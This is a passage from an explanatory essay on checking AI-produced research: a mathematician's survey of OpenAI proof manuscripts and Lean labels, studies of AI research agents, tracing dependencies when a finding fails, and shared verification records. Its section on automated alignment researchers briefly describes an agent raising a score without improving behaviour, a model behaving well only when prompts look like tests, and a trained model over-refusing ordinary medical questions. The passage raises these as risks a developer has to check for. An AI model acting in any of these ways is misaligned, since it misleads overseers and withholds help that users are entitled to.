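Xie has searched 38 of the 372 families for ideas that other mathematicians could reuse, with an AI system reading each one first. He used a lemma (an intermediate result) from one manuscript on the size of logical circuits to derive a more general result, which he plans to publish separately. He didn't run any of the Lean files, and he says that his survey doesn't verify the proofs.

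If the lemma is wrong, Xie's new result is unproven. Someone should check the lemma, by hand or in Lean, before other people rely on the result. That is much less work than checking the whole manuscript, and it may be worth doing even if the manuscript's main claim fails, since the lemma could still be correct.

A single label for the whole family wouldn't show which result had been formalised. In Xie's first count, 19 of the 38 families had a Lean label for the headline result, although he had only partly inspected two of those. For five others, the Lean work covered only a companion result. A reader who saw "formalised" beside one of these five might assume it meant the headline result.

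### Research carried out by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that nobody had published results on. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected the results. Code that runs and experiments that finish are therefore weak evidence that a conclusion is right. Those researchers were well placed to judge, though they may have been hard to satisfy about their own questions. The paper's two case studies can't show how often agents fail. A manager who buys AI-produced research will rarely have such experts to check it.

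Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) studied automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to make AI models behave as their developers intend. A method that does well in an experiment is a good candidate for further experiments, but using it to train a deployed model raises the stakes, so the developer would need more evidence.

The developer should start by ruling out luck. Suppose an agent tries 200 useless methods, and each has a 1% chance of beating the usual method on a noisy test. There is an 87% chance that at least one will appear to work, and on average two will. The developer therefore needs to know how many methods the agent tried, including those it dropped. If the apparent successes are run on a second test that the agent has never seen, with the same 1% chance of a false success, only 0.02 useless methods will pass both tests on average.

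People who didn't run the original experiment should then repeat it from the written description and read the code that calculates the score. An agent working to raise a score may do so without improving the model's behaviour.

The method also has to work on the model the developer wants to train. The developer can train two copies of that model, or of the closest affordable substitute, one with the new method and one without. Tests comparing the two should include behaviour the original score didn't measure. A method that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions might also make it refuse ordinary medical questions, or the model might learn to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test.

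After that, the developer could release the model to a small group first and keep the previous version ready. Restoring it wouldn't remove the new model's answers from training sets that already included them, so the developer should keep those answers out of training sets until the trial ends. None of these checks guarantees that the method is safe, so a named person should decide at the gate whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

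### When a finding fails

Suppose the flushing test goes well and the department signs the contract. Ten days before the work starts, the engineer discovers that the meters in the affected streets were faulty. There is now no evidence that water use there peaks in August.

She should begin by marking the assumption as failed and following the arrows to both claims and the contract, which all rely on it. She also needs to search outside the map, because a neighbouring town may have copied the plan. If every finding has three direct dependents, one failure can affect 39 items within three steps.

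She should tell the person responsible for the contract straight away, before she finishes rechecking. That person needs to know which finding failed, what can still be undone, and when to expect an answer. Waiting for a complete report could use up the ten days.

She next has to decide, for each thing that relies on the research, whether to suspend it or keep using it while she rechecks. If a recheck takes five days and postponing the flushing costs £1,000 a day, the delay costs £5,000. That is worthwhile if she now thinks there is an even chance that flushing is useless, because going ahead would then have an expected loss of £150,000. A leaflet that mentions the summer peak can stay in use with a correction.

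A dependent finding may still be true after its support fails. The streets she flushed in June did stay clearer, and that result doesn't depend on the meters, so claim 2 may still hold with a different explanation. She should record which evidence is still valid, then either restore the claim or withdraw it. Under the minimum rule, anything that still relies on the failed assumption loses its old clearance.

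OpenAI could withdraw the two dependent manuscripts along with the first because it held all three. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public. This helps people see what changed if they noted which version they used, but someone who downloaded a manuscript on the first day may not hear about the correction.

A much larger case may follow from OpenAI's claim in October that it had also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers have used the hypothesis, according to Inc. Russia, and three specialists are coordinating a check of the proof. Many such papers prove only that a problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. If the disproof is correct, those theorems would still be valid, but they would no longer show that the problems are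 hard. The papers state the assumption, so readers can find the affected results with a simple search.

### Sharing records of what people checked

Mathematicians who want to use one of OpenAI's results may each check the same lemma without knowing that someone else has already done it. Several proposals would let people reuse such work:

| Proposal | What it records | Who fills it in | State of development |
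|---|---|---|---|
| Celik and Al-Hashimi's map | Claims and decisions in one research project | The project team, with AI help | Untested proposal |
| Ma's blueprint | The argument of one paper | Its author | Prototype |
| Zong and Zhang's Community Verification Layer | What readers have checked in published work | Any reader with a verified identity | Untested proposal |
| Xie's scoreboard | Lean status and dependencies of 38 families | One outside researcher, with AI help | In use, but doesn't verify the proofs |

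Whether one of Ma's blueprints is worth making depends on how many people will use it. If it takes the author ten hours and saves each checker two, it saves time overall once more than five people check the paper. A claimed solution to a famous problem seems likely to attract that many, but many papers will never have five careful checkers.

Zong and Zhang would have readers supply the records instead. Each record would name the claim and the exact version of the paper, which matters because 14 manuscripts in one collection changed within a day. The checks have eight levels, from noting that a paper is relevant to showing that somebody has used its result successfully. Keeping the levels separate prevents 50 quick endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit.

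Readers would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, because earlier opinions can sway later ones. They could publish under a pseudonym once the organisers had verified their identities. Failed and inconclusive checks would count too, which would spare others from repeating them.

Volunteers would probably still favour the most famous results, so the priority formula is meant to direct some volunteers to neglected ones. Zong and Zhang also concede that a flood of poor papers could gain respectability just by being listed, even as "unverified". Their interface would therefore display "no qualified evaluation recorded". An organisation doesn't have to wait for any of this, since the water department's map would be useful even if nobody outside the department saw it.

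### Would all this checking halt research?

If a specialist needed two weeks for each of OpenAI's manuscripts, checking all 722 would take about 30 working years. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that verifying everything would halt research, so they put checks only at decision gates, and only on the claims that the next decision depends on. Between gates, people can explore as freely as before.

Careful selection can greatly reduce the checking left for people. In *LeanReviewBench*, a software tool traced the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion, a type of random movement, to the 227 items it depended on. Lean had already checked the proofs, so a second tool selected only 14 of those items, about 6%, for someone to compare with their intended meaning. Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so its checkers will usually have more left to do.

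A better objection is that people may choose the wrong claims to check. On Ariane 5, nobody saw that the old trajectory limit mattered until the rocket had failed. The water department could guard against this by setting aside a little time to check claims it considers unimportant. If five out of 100 such claims would change the decision, checking 20 at random gives a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If the checker recognises that claim's importance, the department has good reason to review its ranking before signing anything.
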